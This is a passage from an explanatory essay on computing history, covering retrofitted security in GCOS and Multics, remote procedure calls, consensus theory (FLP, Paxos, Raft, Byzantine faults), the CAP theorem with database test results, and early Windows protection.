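The panel applied them to GCOS, the operating system of the 635, from which the GE 645 had been derived. The 635's bounds register confined a user's program to its own memory, but programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check switched off. Counting the whole supervisor as part of the monitor would not have solved this, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

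Anderson wrote that if a system was not originally designed to be secure, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". The designers of existing systems had expected only accidents, so their controls caught mistakes but did little to stop a user who was deliberately trying to get around them.

Even so, the panel did not rule out adding layers to existing systems. It thought existing machines could support a secure query system, in which people could look things up but not write programs, provided that everyone who built and maintained it was trustworthy. One of its two proposals for a general system was to give each user a simulated computer that could run any operating system they liked, above a small new program that kept the simulated computers apart. The old operating systems could then still run as if each had a machine to itself.

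### Two principles that are hard to add later

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, which they said "serve best as warnings". Of these, complete mediation and least privilege matter most to whether protection can be added to a finished system.

Complete mediation is the reference monitor's rule that the system must check every reference, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery from a crash. If the system stores the result of a check to save time, it must also update that result when someone's permission changes. When a Multics user changed a segment's access list, for example, the system found every descriptor in use for that segment and marked it so that the next reference would trap to the supervisor, which looked up the new rights. A programmer who adds checks one at a time to an older system first has to find every route to the data, because a user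 can bypass all the checks through a single missed route.

Least privilege means that each program and user has only the rights needed for the job. Tymshare's compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX, but its licence let it write to every file there. Programs written when every program could do everything often have no record of which rights they need. If administrators grant such a program too few rights, it stops working, and if they grant too many, it has the same problem as the compiler.

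Saltzer and Schroeder say in a footnote that one could have "a spirited argument" about whether an unprotected system should count as protected once it has been modified. They place most large commercial batch systems in this doubtful category.

### The attack on Multics

Multics had protection in its design from the beginning, so it was a good test of whether that was enough. The Air Force had proposed a project to make Multics more secure, but Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's computer business, replied that it was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then set out to show otherwise. They published their evaluation in 1974 and reprinted it with a retrospective in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002).

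They aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the procedures for maintaining the system, and succeeded in all three.

The hardware flaw involved an instruction that executed another instruction stored elsewhere. If a program arranged the two in a specific way, the GE 645 ignored the access bits and let the program read or write a segment it had no right to use. This broke the rule of complete mediation in the part of the machine built to enforce it. Honeywell said informally that the error came from a modification that engineers had made to the processor at MIT and then to those at every other site.

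Flaws in Multics let the testers change the user identity the system had recorded for them. They used this to insert a trap door, hidden code that gave access to anyone who knew a 72-bit key, and to reset the dates that would have revealed the change. They later put a harmless version into the software for the next Multics machine, and Honeywell distributed it to customers, including the Pentagon. Although the published report hinted at the trap door, no one found it until about a year later, during an audit at General Motors.

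Karger and Schell estimated that all this took no more than 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. They judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics would have the necessary skill.

These findings complicate the advice to design security in from the start, since the designers of Multics did this and the system still failed. But Karger and Schell found Multics much better than its competitors and thought it could serve users who all had at least Secret clearance. For more open use, they wanted its supervisor restructured around a small core that people could verify. The Air Force funded that work but stopped it in August 1976, so no one learned whether it would have succeeded.

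Improvements to the existing system went further. Honeywell added mandatory access controls and more auditing, and in 1985 Multics received a B2 rating from the US government's National Computer Security Center, a high grade, though below the top one, A1. The original structure made these additions much easier than they were on other systems. Multics is therefore evidence that sound design matters and that a soundly designed system can be substantially improved later.

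### Patching and its defenders

By 2002 Karger and Schell thought security had become worse. They partly blamed the makers of small and personal computers, who had decided that a machine with one user needed less protection. The software was already built on that decision when people connected those machines to the internet. Karger and Schell thought later attempts to add protection were too complicated. The module and sample rules for one Linux security extension took up about 1,767 kilobytes, compared with 628 for the whole Multics supervisor of 1973, though they called these figures "quite inexact".

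They also described an alternative that had worked. Engineers had built a new security core for the VAX, a popular computer of the 1980s, and designed it for the A1 rating. The existing operating system and its applications ran on top of the new core with good compatibility.

Their objection to patching goes back to Anderson's panel. A team that tries and fails to break into a system has shown only that it didn't find a hole, so fixing each hole as it turns up never establishes that the system is secure. CERIAS's *Patching is Not Security* (2014) makes the point more bluntly, arguing that whatever made a patch necessary was already a failure. Patches can also do damage. *Fixing Holes* (2012), a comment on plans to make US federal contractors start patching within 72 hours, supports the aim but warns that some patches contain faults and others remove accidental features that important software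 depends on.

On the other side of the argument, Vice's *patching is failing as a security paradigm* explains that most software makers build systems they can repair quickly, and that people accept the flaws because mistakes have usually had minor consequences, although this reasoning breaks down for cars and medical devices. Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) disputes Schell's claim, made at a conference, that the techniques of the 1980s produced bug-free software. It replies that such software is merely too hard to patch, so its owners have to protect it by controlling everything around it.

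Karger and Schell's own paper contains evidence of gradual improvement. Some widely used systems had recently begun to use a processor feature that stops data from running as a program, a protection Multics had offered decades earlier. Linux was gaining mandatory access controls. To argue that such steps fell short, they compared the systems' design and size but not how often attackers succeeded. They were also not detached observers, since Schell had managed Anderson's study for the Air Force and had helped design one of the secure systems that their paper presents as a success.

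Honeywell put the Multics enhancements into the standard product, so all application developers had to make their software work under the new controls. Other manufacturers sold similar enhancements as options, and many developers didn't know they existed.

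## Why is a program spread over several machines not just a slower local one?

CTSS and Multics each had a supervisor that could monitor every program on the machine and detect when one had stopped. By the early 1980s, many organisations had networks of smaller computers, and a program on one machine often needed a service that ran on another. Programmers hoped to keep writing programs as if everything ran on one machine, with the network as an added layer they could ignore.

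### The remote procedure call

Programmers build software from procedures, pieces of code that each do one job. One part of a program calls a procedure, gives it data and waits for the result. Lampson (1981) suggested in *Remote Procedure Calls* that if calls to other machines behaved exactly like ordinary calls, programmers could stop worrying about most of the problems networks cause.

Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984) describes a system they built at Xerox that let a program on one machine call a procedure on another.

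1. The program makes an ordinary call to a small stand-in procedure, or stub, on its own machine.
2. The stub packs the data into messages, and the network software sends them.
3. A second stub on the other machine unpacks the data and makes an ordinary call to the real procedure.
4. The result returns the same way, while the first program waits.

Before Birrell and Nelson built their package for remote calls, only a few communication experts among their colleagues had written programs that worked together over the network. They tried to keep remote calls as close as possible to local ones. For example, they set no time limit on a call because local calls have none, though most similar packages did set one. Programmers still had to handle reports of crashed machines and broken connections, and Birrell and Nelson listed "independent failure of components" among the fundamental difficulties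 that would remain.

By the 1990s, programmers organised much of their code into objects, which combine data with the procedures that work on it, and new systems let them use an object the same way whichever machine it was on. Supporters of this approach thought a team could write the whole program first, decide later which parts to put on which machines, and deal with crashes last, during testing.

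### Four differences between local and remote calls

In *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems, a maker of networked workstations, argued that this plan would fail. The engineers described four differences between local and remote calls.

The most obvious difference is latency, the time a call takes. When Waldo and colleagues wrote, a remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one, but they thought latency was in many ways the least fundamental difference because a slow call still gives the right answer. Networks may get faster, and a programmer can put two parts that constantly exchange messages on the same machine. If latency were the only difference, a program spread over several machines would be just a slower local one.

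The difference between local and remote memory access is harder to hide. Local programs often pass a procedure the address of some data instead of the data itself, but the same address on another machine refers to something else. The system could control every memory reference, or programmers could use a language without addresses. Either would work in principle, but programmers would have to give up some familiar habits.

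The third difference is partial failure, in which one part of a system stops while the rest carries on. When something fails on a single computer, either everything stops or the operating system can find out what happened. No part of a network has such a complete view. If a reply doesn't arrive, the caller can't tell whether the other machine crashed before doing the work, crashed after finishing it, or is just slow, or whether the connection broke.

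The fourth difference is concurrency. Calls from several machines can reach an object at the same time, in an order that no one controls. Programs on a single machine can overlap too, but the programmer can use the operating system to control the order when it matters.

Waldo and colleagues doubted that it was even logically possible to hide partial failure and concurrency. In one of their examples, a program sends a directory service a request to remove a name, gets no reply, and repeats the request until it succeeds. But the first request may have worked and only the reply been lost. If another program has since added the same name, the second request deletes that new entry.

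To prevent this, the directory service needs a new operation that lets a program lock the directory while it makes a change, and the programs that use the service have to be rewritten to call it. Making the service more reliable would not prevent the problem. Similarly, a service that queues jobs can't recognise a repeated request unless each request carries its own number. Both faults are in the interface, the set of requests that programs can make, so fixing them requires redesigning it.

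### Sun's Network File System

Sun's own Network File System (NFS) let a workstation use files on a server as if they were on its own disk. Its designers wanted existing programs to work with it, so they kept the usual operations for opening, reading, writing and closing a file. On a local disk, these operations rarely failed, and when they did, the cause was usually serious, such as a full or broken disk. Many programs had no code to handle a file that was temporarily unavailable.

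NFS gave administrators two ways to deal with a server that stopped responding. With a soft mount, the program received an error after a set number of attempts. Programs that didn't expect the error could easily corrupt their files, and administrators failed to prevent this by adjusting the time limits and the number of attempts. With a hard mount, the program waited until the server came back, so one dead server could freeze many workstations, including some that seemed unrelated to it. By 1994 almost everyone used hard mounts.

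NFS was an added layer, and old programs did run on it. Waldo and colleagues called it arguably the most successful distributed application anyone had produced. But they thought it worked only for fairly small groups of machines in one place, where an administrator had the overall view that the network lacked and could find the dead server and restart it. A layer can therefore hide the network badly and still be worth having. Waldo and colleagues' paper relies on examples like this and has no figures on how often such failures happened.

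The proposed remedy left most local code unchanged. Programmers would decide from the start which objects other machines could use, and would add the operations needed to recover from partial failure only to those objects.

### Consensus and the 1985 theorem

If a service keeps its data on one machine, a crash of that machine stops the service. Engineers therefore keep copies on several nodes, and the copies stay the same only if every node makes the same changes in the same order. Deciding that order is a consensus problem. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* gives three conditions for a solution:

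- agreement: all working nodes decide on the same value;
- validity: a working node proposed that value;
- termination: every working node decides in a finite time.

This would be easy if nothing ever failed, because one node could make every decision and tell the others. But if that node goes silent and the others wait for it, they may wait forever. If they choose for themselves instead, the silent node may turn out to be only slow, and may already have told someone a different decision.

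In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous system if even one node may crash. In such a system, there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a node runs, and nodes have neither synchronised clocks nor any way to detect a crash. In a deterministic protocol, a node's state and the message it receives determine what it does next, so nodes can't make random choices.

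They assumed that the network eventually delivers every message correctly and exactly once, so lost messages don't cause the difficulty. The result holds even if the nodes choose only between 0 and 1 and only one of them ever has to decide.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some protocol guarantees consensus. The system's configuration at any moment is the state of every node and all messages in transit. A configuration is undecided if the system could still end with either 0 or 1, and settled if only one outcome is possible, even if no node has announced it yet.

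1. At least one starting configuration is undecided. With three nodes, validity means that proposals 0,0,0 must lead to 0 and 1,1,1 must lead to 1. Now change one proposal at a time: 0,0,0; 0,0,1; 0,1,1; 1,1,1. If all four were settled, somewhere in this row a configuration settled on 0 would be next to one settled on 1, and they would differ in only one node's proposal. Suppose that node crashes before doing anything. The other two nodes can't tell the two configurations apart, so they reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
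2. Starting from an undecided configuration, the network can always deliver any given message and leave the system undecided, if it may deliver some others first. Suppose this were false for a message to node N. There would then be two configurations, one step apart, where delivering the message settles the first on 0 and the second on 1 (or the reverse).
   - If another node takes the step between them, it makes no difference whether that step or the delivery comes first. A system settled on 0 could therefore become settled on 1, which is impossible.
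   - If N takes the step, suppose N goes silent just before it. The others must decide without N, since it may have crashed. But N may only be slow, and when it resumes, the system could still go either way, although the others have already decided.
3. The network can repeat step 2 forever, delivering the oldest message to each node in turn. Every message arrives, but no node ever decides.

The protocol gets stuck in this endless run even though no node crashes, because it has to allow for a crash, and a crash looks the same as a delay.

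Such a run needs extremely unlucky timing. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but Fischer and colleagues pointed out that people might still solve such problems in practice. They also gave a protocol that always works if more than half the nodes are alive at the start and none crashes later, so the difficulty comes from crashes while the protocol is running.

On a single machine, a procedure either finishes or fails in a way that its caller or the operating system can detect. When the work depends on agreement between machines, no deterministic protocol can guarantee an outcome without some assumption about timing. This limit comes closer to removing a guarantee that people relied on than Harrison and colleagues' theorem about access rights, which removed none.

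### How designers got around the theorem

Fischer and colleagues suggested either demanding less of a solution or assuming more about timing. One lesser demand is that nodes decide with probability 1. The nodes can then toss coins to break a deadlock, and although an endless run is still possible, its probability is zero.

The simplest assumption about timing is a fixed limit, or timeout, after which a node counts as crashed. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) explains why this isn't enough. If the timeout is too short, every node may soon count as faulty, and a protocol's guarantees don't cover what faulty nodes decide.

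Dwork and colleagues proposed two versions of partial synchrony. In one, messages have a maximum delay but no one knows what it is. In the other, the maximum is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards. A protocol for the second version never lets two nodes decide differently, however late the messages are, but it guarantees a decision only after that moment. A timeout that is too short can therefore waste time but can't cause a disagreement. They also proved that 2*f* + 1 is the smallest number of nodes that can survive *f* crashes under partial synchrony, so five nodes can survive two.

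### A majority protocol with five nodes

The best-known protocol of this kind is Paxos. Lamport (1998) presented it as the procedure of an imaginary parliament on a Greek island, whose members would serve only part-time. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) explains it without the story.

Suppose there are five nodes, and a value is chosen once three of them accept it. Any two groups of three share at least one node. A single round of voting might not be enough, because three rival proposals could get two votes, two votes and one. Nodes must therefore be able to accept another proposal later, without ever replacing a value that a majority has already chosen. Paxos does this by numbering the proposals and using two phases.

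1. In the prepare phase, a node picks a new number and asks a majority to promise not to accept any proposal with a lower number. Each node that replies also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if any.
2. In the accept phase, the proposing node asks the majority to accept a value under the new number. If any of them reported an earlier proposal, it must use the value of the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it can use its own.

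Suppose Ana and Ben have both sent in edits to a shared file. Node A proposes "Ana's edit first" as proposal 1, and A, B and C accept it. A and B then crash. Node E has received Ben's edit but no messages about proposal 1, so it starts proposal 2 to put Ben's edit first. It can query only C, D and itself. C replies that it accepted "Ana's edit first", so E has to propose that instead, and all three accept it.

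D and E would have had to wait if C had crashed too, or if a partition had cut them off from the other three. The CAP theorem deals with the partition case.

Paxos can still run forever without reaching a decision. Suppose node A prepares proposal 1, but before it finishes, node B prepares proposal 2, so the nodes must refuse A's. A then prepares proposal 3, which blocks B's, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. To avoid this, the nodes choose one leader to make all the proposals. Lamport notes that, because of the 1985 theorem, any reliable way of choosing the leader must use either randomness or real time. If two nodes both act as leader, progress may stop, but no two nodes will learn different decisions.

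Raft, a later protocol described in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014), uses both randomness and real time. Its leader sends the other nodes regular messages. If a node receives none for a randomly chosen time, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, it starts an election. Each node has one vote per election, and a candidate needs a majority, such as three of five. A node does not vote for a candidate whose record of past commands is less up to date than its own. Because any two majorities overlap, the winner has every command the system has confirmed.

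Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-node system under conditions that encouraged tied elections. When every node waited exactly 150 milliseconds before starting an election, choosing a new leader consistently took more than ten seconds. Varying the wait by up to 5 milliseconds cut the median time to 287 milliseconds. With up to 50 milliseconds of variation, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

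Remote procedure calls remained in use after Waldo's criticism, and Raft's nodes communicate through them. But Raft doesn't treat them like local calls. A node repeats a call until it gets an answer, and the protocol is designed so that receiving the same call twice does no harm.

Consensus protocols were hard to learn. Ongaro and Ousterhout needed almost a year to understand Paxos fully. They designed Raft to be easier, and 33 of 43 students who studied both scored higher on a test of Raft than on one of Paxos. Adding nodes also takes care. If a system grows from three nodes to five and the nodes switch to the new list at different times, two of the original three could elect one leader while the third joins the two new nodes in electing another. Raft therefore requires majorities of both the old and new lists during the changeover.

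### Nodes that lie

In Paxos and Raft, a node may stop but never gives false information. In the example with Ana and Ben, C was the only surviving node that had accepted Ana's edit. If C had falsely reported that it had accepted nothing, E could have put Ben's edit first, contradicting what A and B had recorded.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies nodes that may behave in any way at all, including sending different information to different nodes. Engineers now call such behaviour a Byzantine fault. In the paper, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

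With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports having been told "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received "retreat" has to retreat. A disloyal commander can therefore get two loyal lieutenants to do opposite things.

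Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and get the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

In general, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 nodes to tolerate *f* nodes that send false messages. If 3*f* were enough, three generals could each simulate *f* nodes and reach agreement even with one traitor among them, which is impossible.

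Signed messages that no one can forge remove this requirement, because a disloyal commander who signs two conflicting orders can be identified from them. This works only if messages arrive within a known time. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony the minimum is 3*f* + 1 even with signatures.

### Traitors and people who disagree

Byzantine faults are the closest that distributed computing comes to parties with conflicting aims, because some participants may work against the others. But the protocols are designed to stop hostile participants from affecting the result, not to find an outcome that takes their wishes into account. When several people have a legitimate say in what an AI system does, the system should not treat any of them as a hostile participant whose wishes can be ignored.

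Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define "bad". They suggested a majority vote. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case "neither decision could be called bad". This is reasonable if the generals all want to win and disagree only about how. If half of them want the opposite of what the other half wants, an even split is the hardest case, and either decision is bad for about half of them.

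Validity is an equally weak requirement, since it only rules out values that nobody proposed. If Ana and Ben propose different travel budgets, Paxos can choose either one, depending on which messages arrive first. Every node then records the same budget, which is all the protocol is meant to ensure.

The Byzantine model also needs a limit on how many nodes misbehave. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues pointed out in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005) that this limit fails when nodes belong to different owners, since every owner may gain by breaking the rules and every node could then count as faulty. They added a category of "rational" nodes, which depart from the protocol only when doing so benefits them.

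They used this model to build a backup service for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory, who store copies of one another's files but would each prefer to do less of the work. The protocol penalises cheating. For example, a node that signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data has supplied signed proof of its misbehaviour. The protocol works even if slightly under a third of the nodes are Byzantine and all the others are self-interested, provided the self-interested nodes do not collude. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in less than four minutes and could recover the data if three of them failed.

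Aiyer and colleagues therefore dealt with a real conflict of interest, but only one over who does the work. They assumed that rational nodes care how much work they do, but not whose requests they handle or in what order. If nodes did care about these things, the protocol could hide a request's sender or contents until the nodes had committed to carrying it out. That might stop Ana's and Ben's computers from favouring their owners' budgets, but either Ana or Ben would still object to the result.

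## What does the CAP theorem rule out, and what does it leave open?

Suppose a partition separates nodes D and E from the other three in the five-node example. Ben's program, which can reach only E, requests the current version of the shared file. E is working normally, but it can't check whether A, B and C have accepted a newer edit. It can return the version it has, which may be out of date, or refuse to answer. A majority protocol such as Paxos makes it refuse. The CAP theorem shows that no protocol can avoid this choice.

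### Brewer's conjecture

Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the search company Inktomi, faced this choice in the 1990s while building services that ran on many machines. Brewer (2012) recalled in *CAP Twelve Years Later* that contracts and revenue depended on keeping those services running, so his team often let some copies of the data go out of date. Many people disliked this because they valued the stricter guarantees of traditional databases. In a talk in 2000, Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together.

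Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved the conjecture using these definitions:

- Consistency means linearizability: all reads and writes fit into one order, as if a single machine had carried them out one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must return that write's value or a later one.
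- Availability means that every request to a working node gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps both of these guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages between nodes.

### The proof with two nodes

Suppose nodes A and B each hold a copy of the $500 travel budget. Assume the system is both consistent and available, and that the network loses every message between the nodes.

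1. Ana asks A to change the budget to $700. A is working, so it has to respond even though it can't reach B. Ana's write is now complete.
2. Ben then asks B for the budget. B is also working, so it has to answer.
3. B has received nothing from A, so its situation is the same as if Ana had never made the change. In that case consistency would require the answer $500, so B answers $500.
4. But Ben's read began after Ana's write had finished, so consistency requires $700. This contradicts the assumption.

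The system can avoid the contradiction only if A refuses Ana's write or B refuses Ben's read, and either refusal breaks availability. This proof requires only a single break in the network, whereas Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's proof requires an endless run of badly timed delays.

Gilbert and Lynch also considered nodes with timers and a known limit on how long a message can take. B can then tell that a message has gone missing, but not what it contained, so the theorem still holds. But timers do allow a system that always answers to be consistent whenever every message arrives, return old data only when some are lost, and catch up within a set time once the network recovers. Without timers, B can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so such a system can't guarantee correct answers even when no messages are lost.

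### Why "pick two of three" is misleading

Networks break whatever the designer chooses, and the system must then give up either consistency or availability. The common summary of the theorem, "pick two of three", is misleading because it suggests that a designer could keep both by doing without partition tolerance. Kleppmann (2015) explains in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* that partition tolerance is an assumption that the network can partition, whereas consistency and availability describe how the system behaves.

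Brewer himself called the "2 of 3" slogan "always misleading", although it had served its purpose of getting designers to consider more kinds of system. Partitions are rare, and a system can be both consistent and available the rest of the time. Even during a partition, it can choose consistency for some operations, data or users and availability for others.

In practice, the choice between consistency and availability arises when an operation times out. The program can cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or go ahead and risk inconsistency. Brewer pointed out that continuing to retry, for instance through Paxos, amounts to choosing consistency.

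The theorem also defines availability very differently from engineers, who normally measure it as the share of requests that succeed within a reasonable time. The theorem sets no time limit, so a service that takes a week to respond can count as available. But the theorem requires an answer from every working node, even one that has lost contact with all the others. A database with one leader may run almost without interruption for years and still count as unavailable, because users can't write when they are cut off from the leader.

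Kleppmann found that the missing time limit leaves a gap in the proof. If every partition eventually ends, B can wait until it hears from A and then answer $700, which satisfies both definitions. The proof therefore works only if a partition can last forever, in which case even eventual consistency, the weaker promise that all copies will match in the end, is impossible. So the original theorem doesn't show that available systems can have eventual consistency but not linearizability, though many people cite it for that. Kleppmann gave a more careful version that does show this, called it "arguably not a very interesting or insightful result", and recommended that designers stop using CAP to justify their decisions.

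The gap matters less in practice than in the mathematics, because users don't wait forever. If Ben's program times out after ten seconds and the partition lasts a minute, B has to either answer without a message from A or let the request fail.

### The cost of consistency when nothing has failed

Even a perfect network takes time to carry a message. If A confirms Ana's change before B has received it, Ben may read the old budget. If A waits for B, Ana has to wait too. A signal in glass fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States, so a coast-to-coast message and its reply take at least 40.

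Kleppmann credits Daniel Abadi with arguing that the trade-off between latency and consistency is as important as the one in CAP. Abadi called the combination PACELC. If there is a partition (P), a system chooses between availability (A) and consistency (C); else (E), it chooses between latency (L) and consistency (C). *NoSQL Databases*, a 2020 survey, notes that PACELC has since been formally proved.

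Kleppmann collected earlier results on how fast operations can be at different levels of consistency. Under linearizability, the time for both reads and writes grows with the network delay. Sequential consistency, a slightly weaker guarantee, lets a node see changes late as long as every node sees them in the same order. If *r* is the time for a read, *w* the time for a write and *d* the network delay, then

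*r* + *w* ≥ *d*.

Reads can be immediate if writes wait, or the other way round. Under causal consistency, neither has to wait for the network. A change never appears before the changes it depends on, but unrelated changes can appear in different orders.

Designers gave up consistency for speed as well as for availability. In Yahoo's PNUTS database, each item had a master copy, usually near the user it belonged to, and other copies could lag behind it even when the network was healthy. But if a partition made the master unreachable, PNUTS by default refused updates to that item. Facebook kept its master copies in one place and let people read from a nearer copy, which might be out of date. After a user changed a page, Facebook sent that user's reads to the master for 20 seconds so that the change didn't seem to vanish.

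### Systems that kept answering

If both sides of a partition accept writes, someone has to decide in advance how to combine them. Brewer describes how Amazon merged two versions of a shopping cart by keeping every item that appeared in either. If a customer had deleted a book on one side, the other side still had it, so the merge put it back. Researchers later developed data structures that avoid this, for example by keeping one set of added items and another of deleted items. Each set only grows, so the two sides can merge them in any order, and the cart contains every added item that is not in the deleted set.

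Neither method helps if Ana sets the travel budget to $700 on one side while Ben sets it to $400 on the other, because the budget can have only one value. Some systems keep the write with the later time stamp. Kyle Kingsbury reported on his blog, Aphyr, that a database called Riak lost 1,434 of 2,000 writes it had confirmed in a test using this rule. All its nodes were connected, but it lost the writes because clients were changing the same data at the same time. Other systems refer conflicts to people, as version-control software does when two programmers change the same line.

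Cash machines limit overdrafts rather than prevent them. A bank could prevent them by refusing withdrawals whenever a machine lost contact with it, but banks earn more when their machines keep working. In Brewer's example, a disconnected machine lets a customer withdraw up to $200. When the connection returns, the bank combines the deposits and withdrawals, in any order, and charges a fee if the account is overdrawn.

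A system that lets both sides of a partition continue relies on its designer knowing which rules the data must obey. The designer has to list every rule, work out which operations could break it and plan a repair. Brewer described this as a hidden drawback of giving up consistency. In a consistent system, rules such as "no account goes below zero" tend to hold even if the designer never wrote them down. The CTSS password accident had a similar cause.

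### Spanner

Google's Spanner is a database with copies around the world, and its designers chose consistency. It divides its data into groups and runs Paxos within each, so during a partition only a side with a majority of a group's copies can update that group's data.

In 2017 Brewer, by then a vice-president at Google, described Spanner as "effectively CA", meaning consistent and available, although strictly it isn't, because it gives up availability during some partitions. Inside Google it was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, or down for less than about five minutes a year, and teams wrote programs without code to handle its outages. Network problems caused under 8 percent of its recorded incidents and none of its large outages, while more than half of the incidents came from users' errors, such as overloading it.

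Brewer gave Google's private network most of the credit for Spanner's availability. Each data centre on that network typically has at least three independent fibre connections, and few organisations control a network like this. Many people assumed that Spanner got around the theorem with its very accurate clocks, but Brewer said the clocks contributed little to its availability. He had not worked on Spanner but admitted to a bias in its favour.

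### Adding replication to a single-machine database

MariaDB is a widely used database that can run on one machine. An extension called Galera Cluster keeps copies of the database on several nodes and lets users read and write on any of them. MariaDB's documentation promised "no lost transactions". A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes effect together or not at all.

Kingsbury's Jepsen project tests such promises by crashing nodes and breaking network connections while programs use a database. *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports tests of three-node clusters. The test programs added numbers to lists, never using the same number twice, so any missing number would reveal a lost write.

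With the settings MariaDB recommended, the cluster regularly lost confirmed writes when all three nodes crashed at about the same time, because the nodes confirmed writes before storing them safely on disk. With a safer setting, the cluster lost confirmed writes only once every few hours of testing. In one run with crashes and partitions, it lost about 19 seconds of confirmed writes across four lists, including all 25 numbers in one list. In mid-2026, MariaDB's *Galera* bug report still listed this fault as critical and unresolved.

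The CAP theorem doesn't require these losses. During a partition, a system must refuse some requests or return old data, but it doesn't have to discard writes it has already confirmed. The cluster also returned old data every few minutes when nothing had failed, despite a documented guarantee that copies would never lag.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had a different problem with MySQL, the database from which MariaDB developed. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut its main East Coast data centre off from its East Coast network hub for 43 seconds, and the resulting disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes.

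GitHub used a program called Orchestrator, whose nodes agreed through Raft on which database server should accept writes. When the main data centre, on the East Coast, lost its connection, the remaining Orchestrator nodes formed a majority and moved this role to servers on the West Coast. But the East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of writes that had not yet reached the West, including 954 on one busy group of servers. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast, and soon each coast had data that the other lacked.

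By the time engineers understood the situation, the West Coast servers had nearly 40 minutes of new writes, and switching back would have risked losing them. Staying in the West made the site unusable for many people, because applications in the East couldn't handle a cross-country delay on most database calls. GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a longer disruption. Its engineers paused some services, restored several terabytes from backups and waited for the copies to catch up. GitHub reported that no user data was lost, though its staff had to reconcile some writes by hand.

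Orchestrator had worked as configured. The Raft nodes agreed on a leader, but that agreement didn't cover the data, and the applications still assumed their database was nearby. As a patch, GitHub planned to stop Orchestrator from moving the primary database role between regions. It also gave new urgency to a much larger project, already under way, to run the site from several data centres at once.

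### Promises withdrawn

When a database ran on one machine, any program that could reach it could expect an up-to-date answer. The CAP theorem rules out extending that guarantee to every copy of a database kept on several machines, because when the network fails, a program may reach a working machine and still get an old answer or none. The theorem doesn't take away any ability to work through a network failure, since a program that couldn't reach the single machine got nothing. But the proof alone is enough to make the move to several machines a redesign for anyone who relied on the guarantee.

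Redis, another popular database that started on one machine, lost 56 percent of writes during a partition in an early test described in Aphyr's *Knossos*. Its author, who writes as Antirez, disagreed with Kingsbury about whether a main server should stop accepting writes when it loses contact with most of its copies. He argued that the server can keep serving its users without harm if they can all still reach it, so the right design depends on which failures one expects. He later added a command that made a program wait until a chosen number of copies had confirmed a write, but acknowledged that this didn't provide consistency in the CAP sense. The company behind Redis eventually began a new version based on Raft. *Redis-Raft 1b3fbf6* (Kingsbury, 2020) reports 21 faults in its development builds, including one that deleted all data whenever the leader changed. The developers appeared to have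 fixed all but one of them by the end of the tests.

Aerospike, a database company, tried both options. After Kingsbury tested its product in 2015, Aerospike apologised for overstating the product's consistency in its marketing and said it had chosen availability. Three years later it offered a separate mode that promised linearizable operations on single records. In *Aerospike 3.99.0.3*, Kingsbury (2018) confirmed that this mode could still lose acknowledged writes if the nodes' clocks differed by more than 27 seconds, a limit the company had documented.

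## When was an existing system patched or wrapped, and when was it replaced?

Multics, capabilities and consensus protocols come to mind first as precedents, partly because they took so much work to build. A fair test of the redesign claim also needs cases where an assumption no longer held but the old system was kept. With personal computers, multiprocessor machines and virtual machines, some old systems were kept and others were replaced.

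### Windows 95 and Windows NT

MS-DOS, which Microsoft supplied for IBM's personal computer in 1981, ran one program at a time for one person. That program could write to any memory address and operate any device, much like a job on a batch machine. Windows began as a program on top of DOS. By Windows 95 it could run several programs at once, and it gave each new 32-bit program its own memory, while older 16-bit programs shared a single block of memory. But every program could still write to a common area that held parts of the system, so one faulty program could crash the whole machine.

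Files had even less protection. FAT, the DOS file system, described each file in a 32-byte record that gave its name, size, date and location on the disk but had no field for an owner. Windows 95 could ask for a user name and password, but anyone could press Escape to dismiss the prompt and then open any file.

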